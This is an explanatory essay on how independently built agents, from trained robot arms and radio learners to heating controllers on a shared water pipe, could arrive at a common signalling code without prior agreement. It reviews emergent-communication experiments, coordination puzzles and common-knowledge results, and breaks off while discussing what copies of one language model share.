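*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on simulated bodies. Each sender was a robot arm with four joints, fixed in place. It received one of ten intents, such as "yes" or "come here", and moved its joints for five time steps. An observer then had to name the intent. Random noise in the movements kept the arms from encoding intents in differences too fine for an observer to see.

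The researchers made some intents more common than others, following Zipf's law, a pattern known from word counts in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With ten intents, the most common occurs about 34 percent of the time. During training, the agents lost reward for wrong guesses and for the effort of speeding up or slowing down the joints. In principle, the unequal frequencies and the penalty for effort single out a code in which the least strenuous movement stands for the most common intent and the most strenuous for the rarest.

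Agents learned to communicate almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but observers could not read senders they had not trained with. Bullard and colleagues then froze the senders, trained a new observer on 80 percent of them, and tested it on the other 20 percent. They varied what observers received during the original paired training (the full movement or only the energy it used) and what the new observer received. They also tried training the senders to move with little effort before any communication began.

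The table gives the new observer's accuracy on senders it had never seen. In each cell, the first figure is without pretraining and the second is with it.

| Original pairs trained on | New observer sees | 2 intents | 5 intents | 10 intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Movement | 75% / 66% | 37% / 44% | 30% / 56% |
| Movement | Energy | 97% / 99.5% | 76% / 70% | 61% / 56% |
| Energy | Movement | 67% / 67% | 44% / 44% | 34% / 35% |
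| Energy | Energy | 99.7% / 99.9% | 60% / 70% | 55% / 56% |
| Always guessing the commonest intent | | 67% | 44% | 34% |

With ten intents, the 34 and 35 percent in the third row are no better than an observer would get by ignoring the arm and always guessing the most common intent. The best result, 61 percent, came when the original pairs had trained on full movements and a new observer saw only energy. Bullard and colleagues attribute this result to pretraining in their introduction, but their detailed results list 61 percent for senders without pretraining and 56 percent for senders with it. Pretraining did help new observers that saw full movements. Their accuracy rose from 30 to 56 percent when the original pairs had also trained on full movements.

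The 61 percent figure is good evidence that energy carried information in a similar way across independently trained senders, but weaker evidence that systems with no shared history could communicate at a first meeting. The observer had already practiced on most of the population, and the researchers had in effect directed it to look only at energy.

### Why the best code was hard to find

The observer first had to discover that energy mattered. A movement consists of the positions, rotations and speeds of several joints over several time steps, and a pair can use any of these to tell intents apart. Training did not reward an observer for preferring energy to, say, the final angle of the second joint, as long as its own sender used that angle consistently. Two movements that use the same energy can look quite different, so a pair could communicate well with a code that would fail with anyone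 else.

The senders also had trouble putting the intents in the right order. Ten intents can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and improving the ranking sometimes brings only a tiny reward. With five intents, the frequencies are about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. By the swap formula, correcting the order of the two most common intents saves 0.22 times the difference in their energies, but correcting the two rarest saves only 0.02 times the difference. In Bullard and colleagues' training runs, the most common intent nearly always kept the lowest energy, while the fourth and fifth kept swapping places and sometimes ended up in the wrong order.

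An ordering mistake is also hard to undo gradually. To swap the energy levels of two intents, a sender has to raise one and lower the other until they pass. Near the crossing point, an observer that sees only energy can't tell the intents apart, so the sender and observer make more mistakes before they save any energy. Training methods that improve a policy in small steps tend to stop before the crossing. The sender may have to change the signals for several intents at once, while the observer changes how it reads them.

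Much simpler agents had some of the same trouble. Bullard and colleagues gave five sender-receiver pairs five intents and ten actions, each action requiring a different amount of energy. Agents scored 0.97 with their own partners, with or without an energy penalty. With strangers, they scored 0.15 without the penalty and 0.58 with it. Always guessing the most common intent would have scored 0.44. The penalty helped a lot, but results varied widely between pairings, and many pairs had evidently not found the best code.

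### Several signals at the same price

The swap formula assumes that every signal has its own cost. When Bullard and colleagues gave their simple agents 17 actions but only five cost levels, scores with strangers fell to 0.35, below the 0.44 for guessing. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, took up this harder case. One action was the cheapest, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with the same cost inside each group. The agents were trained to maximize, apart from a small bonus for exploration,

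Σ_g p(g) [log P(g|g) − 0.3 C(g)],

where p(g) is the frequency of goal g, P(g|g) the probability that the receiver names g when g is the goal, and C(g) the average cost of the sender's action for it.

Two agents that train together have an incentive to use the single lowest-cost action for the most common goal and the four actions in the next group for the other four goals. However, there are 24 equally good ways to match those four actions to the four goals. If two pairs each found such a code and then swapped receivers, the new pairs would agree on the most common goal and, on average, on a quarter of the rest, for a success rate of 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58. The best tenth of self-play runs actually scored 0.57 with partners they had not trained with.

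Other-play can avoid this problem if it is given information about which actions are interchangeable. It then treats the four actions in a group as synonyms and assigns each goal a different energy level. The resulting code uses more energy than the tempting one, but an unfamiliar system that also sorts actions by energy use can read it.

Quasi-equivalence discovery, or QED, finds the interchangeable actions from the agents' own behavior:

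1. It trains a set of sender-receiver pairs separately and keeps the best ones.
2. For every two pairs, it searches for a relabeling of observations and actions that turns one pair's policy into the other's. It measures the remaining difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the difference is small enough, it adds the relabeling to a list.
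4. It trains new pairs by other-play with that list, and repeats the process until agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

| Training method | All costs different: own partner | All costs different: stranger | Shared costs: own partner | Shared costs: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best tenth of runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
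| Other-play with the true symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When every action had a different cost, discarding the poorer self-play runs was enough to make the remaining agents compatible. Ordinary self-play failed in that case because some agents settled on higher-cost codes, while those that found the lowest-cost code could all understand one another's signals. When some actions had the same cost, even the best self-play runs were often incompatible, and the agents needed to know which actions to treat alike.

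Bullard and colleagues also removed the two asymmetries one at a time in the task with shared costs. When goals differed in frequency but actions had no cost, QED's score with strangers fell from 0.93 to 0.27. When actions differed in cost but goals were equally common, it fell to 0.20, the score expected from guessing among five goals. These results agree with the swap formula, in which neither difference helps without the other.

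The experiment used networks with no hidden layers and five goals with known frequencies, and every agent faced the same costs. QED therefore shows that learning can recover a code that shared costs and frequencies single out, but the researchers supplied the agents' agreement about those costs and frequencies. Bullard and colleagues also warn that the method could learn false equivalences from poorly trained pairs, and the new agents would then treat signals with different meanings as synonyms.

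They reserve the term "focal point" for cases where the parties share labels, so they would not apply it to their lowest-cost code. Schelling's broader description also allows an option that stands out because of its cost to be focal, as long as each party expects the other to choose it.

### Salience for simple learners

QED is a fairly elaborate procedure, and the simpler urn learners described earlier only partly adopt a code that earns a higher reward. In *Naturalizing Natural Salience*, VanDrunen and Herrmann gave such learners 16 states and 16 signals. Success with a signal from one favored code earned 10 units instead of 1. On average, the learners ended up using only about half of the favored signals, and raising the reward to 100 or 1,000 made no significant difference. They succeeded more often than learners without a favored code, but their finished codes combined favored signals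 with arbitrary ones.

Salience can also come from what a receiver has learned before the sender starts signaling. In another of VanDrunen and Herrmann's models, the receiver spends between 100 and 10,000 rounds watching a signal channel that is partly correlated with the state, although nobody is using it to communicate. The sender then takes control of the channel. The sender adopted more of the receiver's old associations, and the pair became more accurate, when the correlation was stronger and the receiver had watched for longer. Even a weak correlation had a large effect if the receiver had watched for long enough.

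Charles Darwin imagined a similar origin for language, in which an ape imitated a predator's growl to warn the others. On the loop, heavy water use already lowers the pressure, so a south controller that has monitored the pressure all winter may treat any drop as a sign of heavy demand. Two pairs of controllers in different towns could arrive at the same code this way, because water behaves the same in both.

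LaCroix (2019), in *On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games*, studied a third kind of salience, in which no option stands out at the start. The players are ordinary urn learners most of the time, but with a fixed probability a player takes whichever option has the most balls in the urn instead of drawing at random. A lucky early success is therefore more likely to be repeated than under the plain urn rule. LaCroix found that more salience of this kind led to fewer pooling traps and made codes form faster. It doesn't help strangers, however, because each pair amplifies its own chance successes, which differ from pair to pair.

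### The hydrogen line

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison looked for a focal point that would work between civilizations with no shared history. They pointed out that a long search for a weak signal of unknown frequency is difficult, so a listener on Earth would need to know where to tune for radio signals from another star. They proposed 1,420 megahertz (a wavelength of 21 centimeters), the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves, as a "unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know.

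Morrison, in *Twenty-Five Years of the Search for Extraterrestrial Communications*, recalled that he and his co-author had considered their paper original but rather eccentric, but others took it seriously. *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (Bracewell, May 1960) mentions that the astronomer Frank Drake had described equipment under construction to look for such transmissions.

The salience of the hydrogen line is structural, since hydrogen emits at the same frequency regardless of naming conventions. But physics does not obviously single out one frequency. A sender could reasonably choose hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, which has strong lines near 1,665 and 1,667 megahertz. It might also reasonably prefer twice or half the hydrogen frequency, to avoid the galaxy's natural emission at 1,420 megahertz. Even a sender who chooses the hydrogen line itself could reasonably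 either correct for its planet's motion or leave the signal uncorrected. A relative speed of 30 kilometers per second shifts the signal by about 0.14 megahertz, which is a large shift for a narrowband receiver.

The proposal could still be useful without a unique answer. If there are five plausible frequencies, a listener can check all five, which is far easier than searching the whole spectrum. The lever players couldn't do this because each had to commit to one lever. But a listener who found a transmission at 1,420 megahertz could not tell from the frequency what its pulses meant. Also, no sender has ever confirmed that it reasons as Cocconi and Morrison did.

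### Whose costs, and which variable?

The heating controllers have an easier task than the astronomers because they share a climate, a calendar and a pipe. But the cheapest-code argument also requires both controllers to rank the costs and the frequencies in the same order.

Suppose north uses the code in which a pulse means light demand, a drop means moderate and a rise means heavy. If drops cost less than pulses on south's own equipment, and south assumes the same of north, it will read a drop as light demand and a pulse as moderate. The two then agree only about the rise, and south is right on 10 percent of mornings, compared with 60 percent if it ignored the gauge and always prepared for light demand. If south instead confuses the order of the two most costly changes, it is right on 60 percent of mornings, which is no better than ignoring the gauge. A single mistaken comparison of costs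 can therefore cancel the code's whole benefit or leave south worse off than with no code.

Costs also depend on circumstances that one party may not see. VanDrunen and Herrmann describe Tantalus monkeys in Cameroon, which give a loud alarm call for wild dogs on the savanna but a quiet one for dogs in the forest, where the dogs come with human hunters. The predator is nearly the same, but a loud call is dangerous in the forest. Similarly, north might avoid sudden rises because they strain an old pump that south doesn't know about. The ranking of signals also depends on whose costs count. A drop that takes north little effort may make south's pump work harder, so two owners with separate electricity bills would rank it differently.

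Frequencies cause fewer problems in midwinter than in March. If heavy demand is the most common forecast in January and light demand is the most common in May, the most efficient code reverses at some point between those months. If the north system estimates frequencies from the past month and the south system uses the past year, they will switch on different dates, and their codes will conflict in the meantime. Fixing the code permanently would avoid this only if both makers based it on the same season.

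Even if the rankings agree, south has to infer north's energy use from its gauge. Bullard and colleagues' new observers mostly failed at the equivalent task unless they received the energy values directly. A dip of 2 kilopascals that lasts one minute is deeper than a dip of 1 kilopascal that lasts three minutes, but its depth multiplied by duration is smaller, 2 to 3. If north's energy use rises with that product while south sorts dips by depth, south puts the two signals in the wrong order, even though its readings are accurate and it knows that changes using more energy mean rarer forecasts.

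VanDrunen and Herrmann also modeled learners who must settle on a channel as well as a code. The sender chooses which of two channels to manipulate, and the receiver chooses which to watch. One of the channels indicates the state with some reliability if the sender leaves it alone. A slight correlation between that channel and the state helped the learners settle on it, but a moderate one lowered their average accuracy below what they achieved with no correlation. The receiver tended to watch the informative channel, but an inexperienced sender who manipulated it only made the cue less reliable, so senders learned to use the other one. North could likewise find that its first attempts to signal by pressure make south's predictions worse, and switch to the water temperature, which south isn't watching. A sender may therefore have nothing to gain by adding to a cue that is already very good,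 which qualifies the earlier finding that codes form more easily when they build on cues.

Finally, saving energy and matching the pipe's natural behavior can favor opposite codes. Suppose north has two forecasts to send, light demand on nine mornings in ten and heavy demand on the other, and can signal only with a pressure drop or a rise. If a drop takes 2 units of energy and a rise takes 3, using the drop for light demand takes 2.1 units on average, against 2.9 for the reverse. A drop should therefore mean light demand if the aim is to save energy. But heavy use lowers the pressure, so by resemblance a drop should mean heavy demand. If north minimized energy and south relied on its experience over the winter, each would have a good reason for its code, and south would misread the forecast every morning. Nothing in the pipe determines which reason should prevail, but after a week of warming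 its tanks on light mornings, south would at least have evidence of its mistake.

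## Learning a code by feedback over a noisy channel

A controller that has the code backwards can find this out from its results and switch, but only after repeated trials. On a pipe, each trial lasts as long as the water takes to respond, and noise can make even the right code fail.

### Levels, repeats and time slots

Suppose north can move the pressure over a range of R = 4 kilopascals, and south's readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with standard deviation s = 0.5. North uses m evenly spaced levels, and south takes each reading to mean the nearest one. South then misreads a signal with probability

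2(1 − 1/m) · Q(R / (2(m − 1)s)),

where Q(x) is the chance that a reading is more than x standard deviations too high. With two levels, south misreads 0.003 percent of signals. With four, it misreads 14 percent, because the levels are only 1.33 kilopascals apart.

North could hold each level for longer so that south can average several readings. If the errors are independent, averaging k readings divides the standard deviation by √k, so nine readings per level reduce the four-level error to 0.005 percent. But north then needs nine time slots to send two bits, which it could have sent in two slots by using two levels. Averaging also doesn't correct a slow drift, such as the water cooling overnight, because the drift shifts all nine readings together.

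A time slot has to last at least as long as the pressure takes to settle, or each signal overlaps the next. South's readings also have to line up with the slots. If they start half a slot late, every reading mixes two signals.

Noise slows learning too, because a failure no longer proves that the codes differ. Say there are two forecasts and south misreads one signal in ten. If the codes match, south fails on 10 percent of mornings, and if they are opposite, it fails on 90 percent. Each failure multiplies by 9 the odds that the codes are opposite, and each success divides those odds by 9. If south switched codes after every failure, it would abandon a working code about once every ten mornings.

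### A partner whose language is unknown

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication deals with noise but sets meaning aside, and assumes that the two parties already have a protocol. *Universal Semantic Communication I* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) gave a general answer by defining success as reaching a goal, not as attaching the same meaning to the same words. One example is a computer that has to print a page but doesn't know which format the printer accepts. It can send the page in one format after another and check what comes out.

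Their model has a user, a server that may be able to help it, and a world in which both act. A referee, which exists only in the mathematics, determines from the world's whole history whether the user reached its goal. On the loop, south can be the user, north the server, and the two buildings the world. The referee might require south's tanks to be warm on heavy mornings and cold on light ones, with only finitely many exceptions.

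North counts as helpful if there is some strategy by which south could reach the goal with north's help. South doesn't have to know that strategy in advance, but it needs a test it can run on its own information to check whether it is making progress, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. The test is safe if it keeps giving a negative result whenever south is failing. It is viable if, with some suitable helper, the negative results eventually stop. Noise doesn't rule out such a test, because one version of the definition allows up to a one-in-three chance that the test doesn't detect a failure within a set time limit.

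Goldreich and colleagues proved that if every server in a class is helpful in a way that such a test can confirm, one "universal" strategy reaches the goal with all of them. With it, the user goes through a list of all possible strategies, following each until the test comes out negative. Since a working strategy is on the list, the user reaches it after a finite number of failures.

This search needs a verifiable goal. If nobody metered the water in south's building and the tenants never complained, south could not tell a wrong reading of the pressure from the right one. The goal must also be forgiving, because the search makes mistakes before it finds the right code. If one wrong guess on a cold morning burst a pipe and closed the building for the winter, south would have only one try, and with three signals its chance of guessing right would be one in six. *Universal Semantic Communication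 II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) also requires the parties' goals to be compatible, which rules out cases where north gains when south misreads its signals.

Whether verification is necessary depends on the task. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a universal strategy requires sensing if the task ends after a finite time, but not always if it goes on forever. In Juba and Sudan's original example, the ability to verify answers limits which problems can be solved. A weak computer has to get the answer to a yes-or-no problem from a powerful one whose language it hasn't been given. Juba and Sudan showed that it can do this for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but not for problems outside that class. When the weak computer has no way to check an answer, it can't determine whether the powerful one solved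 the problem or misinterpreted the request.

The universal strategy can be very slow. Eight forecasts allow 40,320 possible codes. If south tried them in random order, one an hour, finding the right one would take 2.3 years on average, even if an hour were always enough to reject a wrong code. Goldreich and colleagues present the strategy as proof that success is possible and don't recommend using it. They also prove that no universal strategy can do much better against some classes of servers. For more natural classes, they conjecture that the time needed could grow with the logarithm of the right strategy's position on the list.

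The heating code would be one of the easier cases if north kept its code fixed and south learned north's actual demand each hour. South could then record which signal came before which demand instead of testing whole codes, and after seeing seven of the eight pairs it could infer the last. With equally likely forecasts and no noise, this takes about 14 hours on average, close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible codes (40,320), which is 15.3.

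### Radios that echo each other

Sahai, Sanz and colleagues (2020), in *Blind interactive learning of modulation schemes*, gave each of two radio agents the goal of getting its own message back from the other. Each agent could check whether it had succeeded without knowing the other's code. Each has a modulator, which turns bits into radio symbols, and a demodulator, which turns the symbols it receives back into bits. In the main experiments a symbol carries two bits, so there are four possible symbols. The modulator represents each symbol as a point in a plane, whose two coordinates together determine the amplitude and phase of the radio wave. A limit on average power stops the agents from overcoming the noise by moving the points ever farther apart.

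One round of training works like this:

1. The speaker picks a random sequence of bits that fills 256 symbols, and sends it.
2. The echoer demodulates the noisy symbols as well as it can.
3. The echoer sends the bits it has read back through its own modulator.
4. The speaker demodulates the echo, compares it with the original bits and adjusts both its modulator and its demodulator.
5. The two agents swap roles.

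The speaker's modulator learns by trial and error. During training it shifts each symbol by a small random amount, and shifts that led to wrong bits in the echo become less likely. Its demodulator learns by treating the echo as a noisy copy of what the speaker sent. The echoer learns nothing in that round because it has no access to the bits the speaker chose.

Sahai and colleagues compared this method with three that share more information. In one, both agents know the training sequence in advance, so the echoer can correct its own readings. In another, the receiver also reports its errors to the sender over a separate link. In the third, the separate link carries gradients, which specify how a change in each symbol would affect the receiver's errors. The table shows how many training symbols the agents exchanged before at least 90 percent of 50 runs came close to the best possible scheme.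 It also includes my conversion to slower channels.

| What the agents share | Symbols | At one a second | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence and gradients | 2,048 | 34 minutes | 34 hours |
| Training sequence and losses (error scores) | 2,816 | 47 minutes | 47 hours |
| Training sequence only | 25,600 | 7 hours | 18 days |
| None of these | 115,200 | 32 hours | 80 days |
| None of these, but one agent uses a fixed standard scheme | 18,432 | 5 hours | 13 days |

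"Close" means within 3 decibels, so a learned scheme passes if it makes no more errors than the standard one would with half the signal power. This threshold allows roughly 6 percent of bits to be wrong after a round trip, compared with 1 percent for the standard scheme at full power. By the end of training, though, the typical pair performed almost as well as the standard scheme.

Losing the separate link made learning about nine times slower, and losing the shared training sequence made it another 4.5 times slower. Learning with a partner whose scheme was fixed more than offset the second slowdown. When both agents learn, each has to improve its own signals while the other's are changing, so a change that would have helped earlier may now do harm. On the loop, it would therefore help if one controller kept its code fixed while the other adapted.

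### Eighty days on a pipe

The figures in the table seem to include only the 256 training symbols sent in each round, not the 256 echoed back. If the echo takes as long as the message, sending 115,200 training symbols and receiving their echoes would take 64 hours at one symbol a second, or 160 days at one a minute. At one an hour, the training symbols would take 13 years even without the echoes.

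Those times are also for the fastest learners. When Sahai and colleagues gave both agents slower learning settings, the agents needed 528,384 symbols, which would take about a year at one a minute. Larger codes also took longer, and the fast learners needed 238,080 symbols for a code with three bits per symbol and 2,734,592 for one with four. Going from two bits per symbol to four multiplied the number of symbols needed by six when the agents shared a training sequence and by 24 when they didn't.

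More noise also slowed learning. In a separate set of runs, agents needed 309,760 symbols at a noise level where the standard scheme would get 0.001 percent of bits wrong, 404,480 at 1 percent, and 901,120 at 10 percent. But in some runs at the lowest noise level, the agents never found a good scheme. The researchers suggest that moderate noise helps more runs succeed, much as Barrett's urn learners did better with imperfect memories.

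These times are only a rough guide, because a heating pipe differs from a radio scheme with two coordinates per symbol. Sahai and colleagues also assume that the radio channel stays the same throughout training, but a heating loop may not. Over 80 days, the loop can go from January to April, so the agents might still be learning the winter's noise when winter ends.

Pretrained systems might need far fewer symbols. These learners started from random settings, so they had to discover that symbols should be far apart and how noise spreads them, as well as which bits each symbol should stand for. A controller that already understood pressure and noise could start with four well-spaced levels and would only have to settle which of the 24 ways of labeling them to use. In the terms of Goldreich and colleagues, it would put the more likely codes at the top of its list, so it would lose little time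 if its guess was right and still succeed eventually if it was wrong.

Sahai and colleagues propose meta-learning, in which an agent practices on many partners so that it can learn quickly from a new one, but they did not test it. The result with the fixed partner also suggests that prior knowledge helps, since having one competent party cut the number of symbols needed to about a sixth. However, that party used a scheme engineers had designed for this kind of channel. A pretrained controller with a strong but mistaken expectation, such as that a drop always means heavy demand, could learn more slowly than one with no expectation.

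### A perfect echo with the wrong labels

The echo test can succeed even when the second agent misunderstands the message, and more training doesn't fix this. In an example from Sahai and colleagues, the first agent sends its symbol for 00, and the second reads it as 11. The second agent echoes with its own symbol for 11, which the first reads as 00, the message it sent.

In general, write M₁ and M₂ for the two modulators and D₁ and D₂ for the demodulators. Training can ensure that

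D₁(M₂(D₂(M₁(p)))) = p

for every message p, but not that D₂(M₁(p)) = p. The second agent may relabel every message by some permutation, as long as the return journey undoes it. With four symbols there are 24 permutations, all of which produce perfect echoes in both directions, and only one of them makes the agents' labels match. The same algebra applies to a learner whose partner uses a fixed standard scheme. It can learn to use all the standard symbols and still attach the wrong bits to them.

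Suppose north lowers the pressure on the loop to signal a heavy forecast, and south reads the drop as "light". South echoes with its own signal for light demand, a rise, and north reads the rise as "heavy". The exchange passes the echo test, but south leaves its tanks cold. The echoes show that south can tell north's signals apart despite the noise in the pipe. To settle what the signals stand for, the controllers need evidence from outside the exchange, such as the hot water that north's tenants draw an hour later. Sahai and colleagues likewise say that a higher-level protocol with more knowledge of the context would have to sort out the labels.

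An echo doesn't even guarantee that the partner has decoded anything. An agent could pass the test by sending back the raw waveform, and a pipe that reflected pressure waves might do the same. The researchers rule this out by assuming that both agents want to communicate and therefore won't merely mimic.

### What the radios had agreed on

Although the agents had no common code, their designers had settled a good deal for them:

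- They take turns perfectly, and there are never more than two of them.
- Whoever receives a message reads it and echoes it.
- Every symbol carries the same number of bits, which both agents know.
- Symbols start at times known to both, with no offset in timing, frequency or phase.

The agents didn't have to work out which signals were messages, because the channel carried nothing else. North and south have no rule that reserves their channel for messages or tells them to echo what they receive. If south didn't already know about echoing, it would have no reason to answer north's dip with a movement of its own, and north's test would fail however well south understood the dip.

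Sahai and colleagues also tried the method on two physical radios joined by a cable that weakened the signal. The radios took longer to learn than the simulated agents, but about the same share of runs eventually succeeded. The radios needed one more agreement, a fixed prefix before each batch of symbols, which the receiver used to detect the batch and correct for distortion.

The hardware caused another problem that north and south could face. The receivers automatically shifted incoming signals so that their average was zero. During training, the agents' symbols often drifted off center, the receivers shifted them back, and the resulting errors made the learning fail. South's pump does something similar when it holds the pressure steady, since it may cancel the changes north is trying to make.

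When the researchers forced the symbols to be exactly centered, some runs got stuck with two pairs of symbols in almost the same place. The agents had four symbols but could reliably tell apart only two. This resembles the partial pooling of urn learners. Sahai and colleagues think that two symbols would have had to move apart at the same time, which is difficult to learn from noisy feedback. Having each agent apply a mild penalty to itself for being off center solved the problem.

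### Partners of different designs

Sahai and colleagues built two kinds of learner, one from small neural networks and one from polynomials, each with a fast and a slow version. They call two agents with the same design and settings "clones", but these start from different random weights, so they are not copies of one trained model. The table gives the number of symbols for each pairing when the agents share no training sequence.

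| | Fast network | Slow network | Fast polynomial | Slow polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network | 115,200 | 528,384 | 404,480 | 528,384 |
| Slow network | | 528,384 | 768,000 | 690,176 |
| Fast polynomial | | | 528,384 | 690,176 |
| Slow polynomial | | | | 690,176 |

They conclude that learning with a partner of a different design is not intrinsically harder than learning with one of the same design. Most of the results in the table support this. A slow polynomial learner reached a good scheme sooner and more reliably when paired with a fast network than with another slow polynomial learner.

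The exception is the slow network paired with the fast polynomial learner. Each needed 528,384 symbols with its own kind, but together they needed 768,000, about 45 percent more. That is the full length of the training run, so this pair only just reached the 90 percent mark. The researchers round the three results to around 700,000 and describe them as very similar. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because they tested the agents at widely spaced points late in training, and a few slow runs out of 50 can decide when a pair reaches 90 percent. Even so, the table shows only that any penalty for pairing different kinds of agents was small compared with the effect of learning speed, not that there was none.

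The two kinds of agent were also fairly similar. One team had designed both, tuned them by hand for this task, and given them the same echo rule and the same way of learning from it. Heating controllers that two companies built independently would probably differ more.

### Must they know that they share a code?

An echo lets a party confirm that its message came back, but the other party can't be sure the echo arrived. The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced a well-known puzzle about this. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and neither will attack unless it is sure the other will. The generals start with no plan and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

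If one general proposes attacking at dawn, he can't count on the other to join him until he gets a confirmation. But she can't count on him until she knows that her confirmation arrived, and so on. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some exchange were enough, and take the shortest one. The sender of its last message attacks without knowing whether that message arrived, so the receiver must attack even if it didn't. The exchange would therefore have been enough without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

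*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) generalized the result, showing that the generals can attack together only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Halpern and Moses also proved, as *Common Knowledge Revisited* explains, that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. Each message that arrives adds only one more level of one general knowing what the other knows, and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

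The generals' difficulty with a messenger also arises with a pipe. Both gauges respond to the same water, but north can't be certain what south's noisy gauge showed. If each drop reliably appeared on both gauges, and both controllers had this fact built in, a drop would resemble an announcement made aloud to a whole class.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that even a very long chain of confirmations can fail to replace common knowledge. Two players usually do best with a safe action. On some days they both do better if both take a risky action, but a player who takes it alone loses more than each would have gained if both had taken it. Only the first player learns which kind of day it is. On days when the risky action is better for both, the players' computers automatically send a message and then confirmations back and forth until one gets lost.

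If each message has a 5 percent chance of getting lost, a player who has sent one and received no answer has two explanations. Either the message was lost (5 percent), or it arrived and the answer was lost (95 percent of 5 percent, or 4.75 percent). The first is slightly more likely, at 51 percent. If a partner who hasn't received the message would play safe, the player should play safe too, because a loss is more likely than a gain and also larger. This argument starts with a first player who knows that it is an ordinary day, and it repeats for each additional message. In equilibrium, neither player takes the risky action, even after 50 confirmations.

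Later papers differ on how far this result extends. *Faulty Communication* found that it holds under more realistic timing and in games with more than two players. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) changed how the players get their information. A mediator informs both on equal terms, and they can coordinate on the risky action if messages rarely get lost, although they have at most mutual knowledge of the game (each knows which game they are playing, but this isn't common knowledge). So at least part of the difficulty in coordinating comes from the chain of confirmations, not just from the lack of common knowledge. People are also unlikely to carry the reasoning through 50 steps, given the evidence that most stop within three.

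Both puzzles concern a single joint action that is dangerous to take alone. But the controllers use a heating code every day, and a misread signal only wastes some heat. Each controller can keep using the code simply because it has worked, as the urn learners did.

The psychologist Dale Barr argued in *Establishing conventional communication systems* (Barr, 2004) that conventions don't need common knowledge. He cited experiments in which listeners considered objects that they knew the speaker couldn't see. If people don't reliably use what they know about each other's knowledge, he argued, their language can hardly depend on it. He then simulated populations of agents that had four meanings and four forms to express them. The agents met in pairs, found out whether each message had succeeded, and adjusted only their own codes. No agent represented what the population as a whole was doing.

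With one learning rule, based on small neural networks, every population reached a single code. Populations of 10,000 needed 178 rounds on average, only 86 more than populations of 100. In 178 rounds an agent can meet at most 2 percent of 10,000 others, so none could have learned the common code by surveying the population. (Barr had first searched for good learning settings, and many of the settings he tried never led to a common code.)

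Under his second rule, an agent keeps a form that worked and may swap a form that failed with its least reliable one. A longer memory made things worse under this rule. Populations of 100 agreed fastest when agents remembered two previous interactions, and never agreed within 10,000 rounds when they remembered more than ten. Because everyone's code is changing, old successes soon become poor evidence of what others will do next. The second rule also failed completely in populations of 1,000 or more, unless the agents mostly met their neighbors. When each agent interacted with about nine others, 85 percent of populations of 1,000 reached a common code within 1,000 rounds.

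Barr's simulations are good evidence that a common code can form without common knowledge, but not that it can form without other help. All the agents in a population used the same learning rule and the same four forms, and both members of a pair received built-in feedback on whether they had understood each other. North and south would have to get that feedback from the hot water.

Common knowledge matters more when a pair has to change its code. Halpern and Moses give the example of a new convention in a computer network, which its initiators would like to make common knowledge. Suppose that light demand becomes more common in spring, and swapping two signals would save energy. North can announce the change, but it can't be certain that south read the announcement, and south can't be certain that its confirmation got through. If even one mismatched morning were intolerable, they could never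 make the change. Halpern and Moses describe weaker kinds of shared knowledge that real systems can attain, in which everyone learns a fact eventually, or within a fixed time. That would be enough here if both buildings can tolerate a few cold mornings while south catches up.

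## What copies of one model share

Suppose one company supplies both controllers, and each runs its own instance of the same trained language model. The buildings still have different owners, and the pipe is still the only link between them. Running the same model does not necessarily mean that the controllers already have a code, or that they will have one as soon as they need it.

The argument for this has three steps:

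1. Copies have the same dispositions, so they would do the same thing in the same situation.
2. Each copy can therefore predict the other by asking what it would do itself in the other's place.
3. Both will therefore settle on the same code without exchanging anything.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a similar way of reasoning in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) and called it superrationality. Superrational players assume that all the other players are superrational too, and that superrational players who face the same problem choose the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A rational player in standard game theory defects. A superrational player compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, because it assumes both players will choose alike,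 and so cooperates.

Superrationality is not a mainstream idea in game theory, and its main assumption is hard to defend between strangers, though it is much closer to the truth between copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, superrational players know which matching outcome to aim for because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. When two codes are equally good, though, north can be sure that it should use the same one as south and still not know which. The copies will agree only if whatever breaks the tie in north breaks it the same way in south.

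### Weights, base, family and design

People use "the same model" for several degrees of similarity, and the argument gets weaker from one to the next.

| What two systems share | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Two running instances of one model | The same probabilities for the same input |
| A common base model | Two versions that different companies trained further from one starting model | Similar habits, except where the further training changed them |
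| A common family | Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, from the company Meta | Often similar habits, but no guarantee |
| A common design | Two networks with the same layout, trained from different random weights | Possibly no habits in common |

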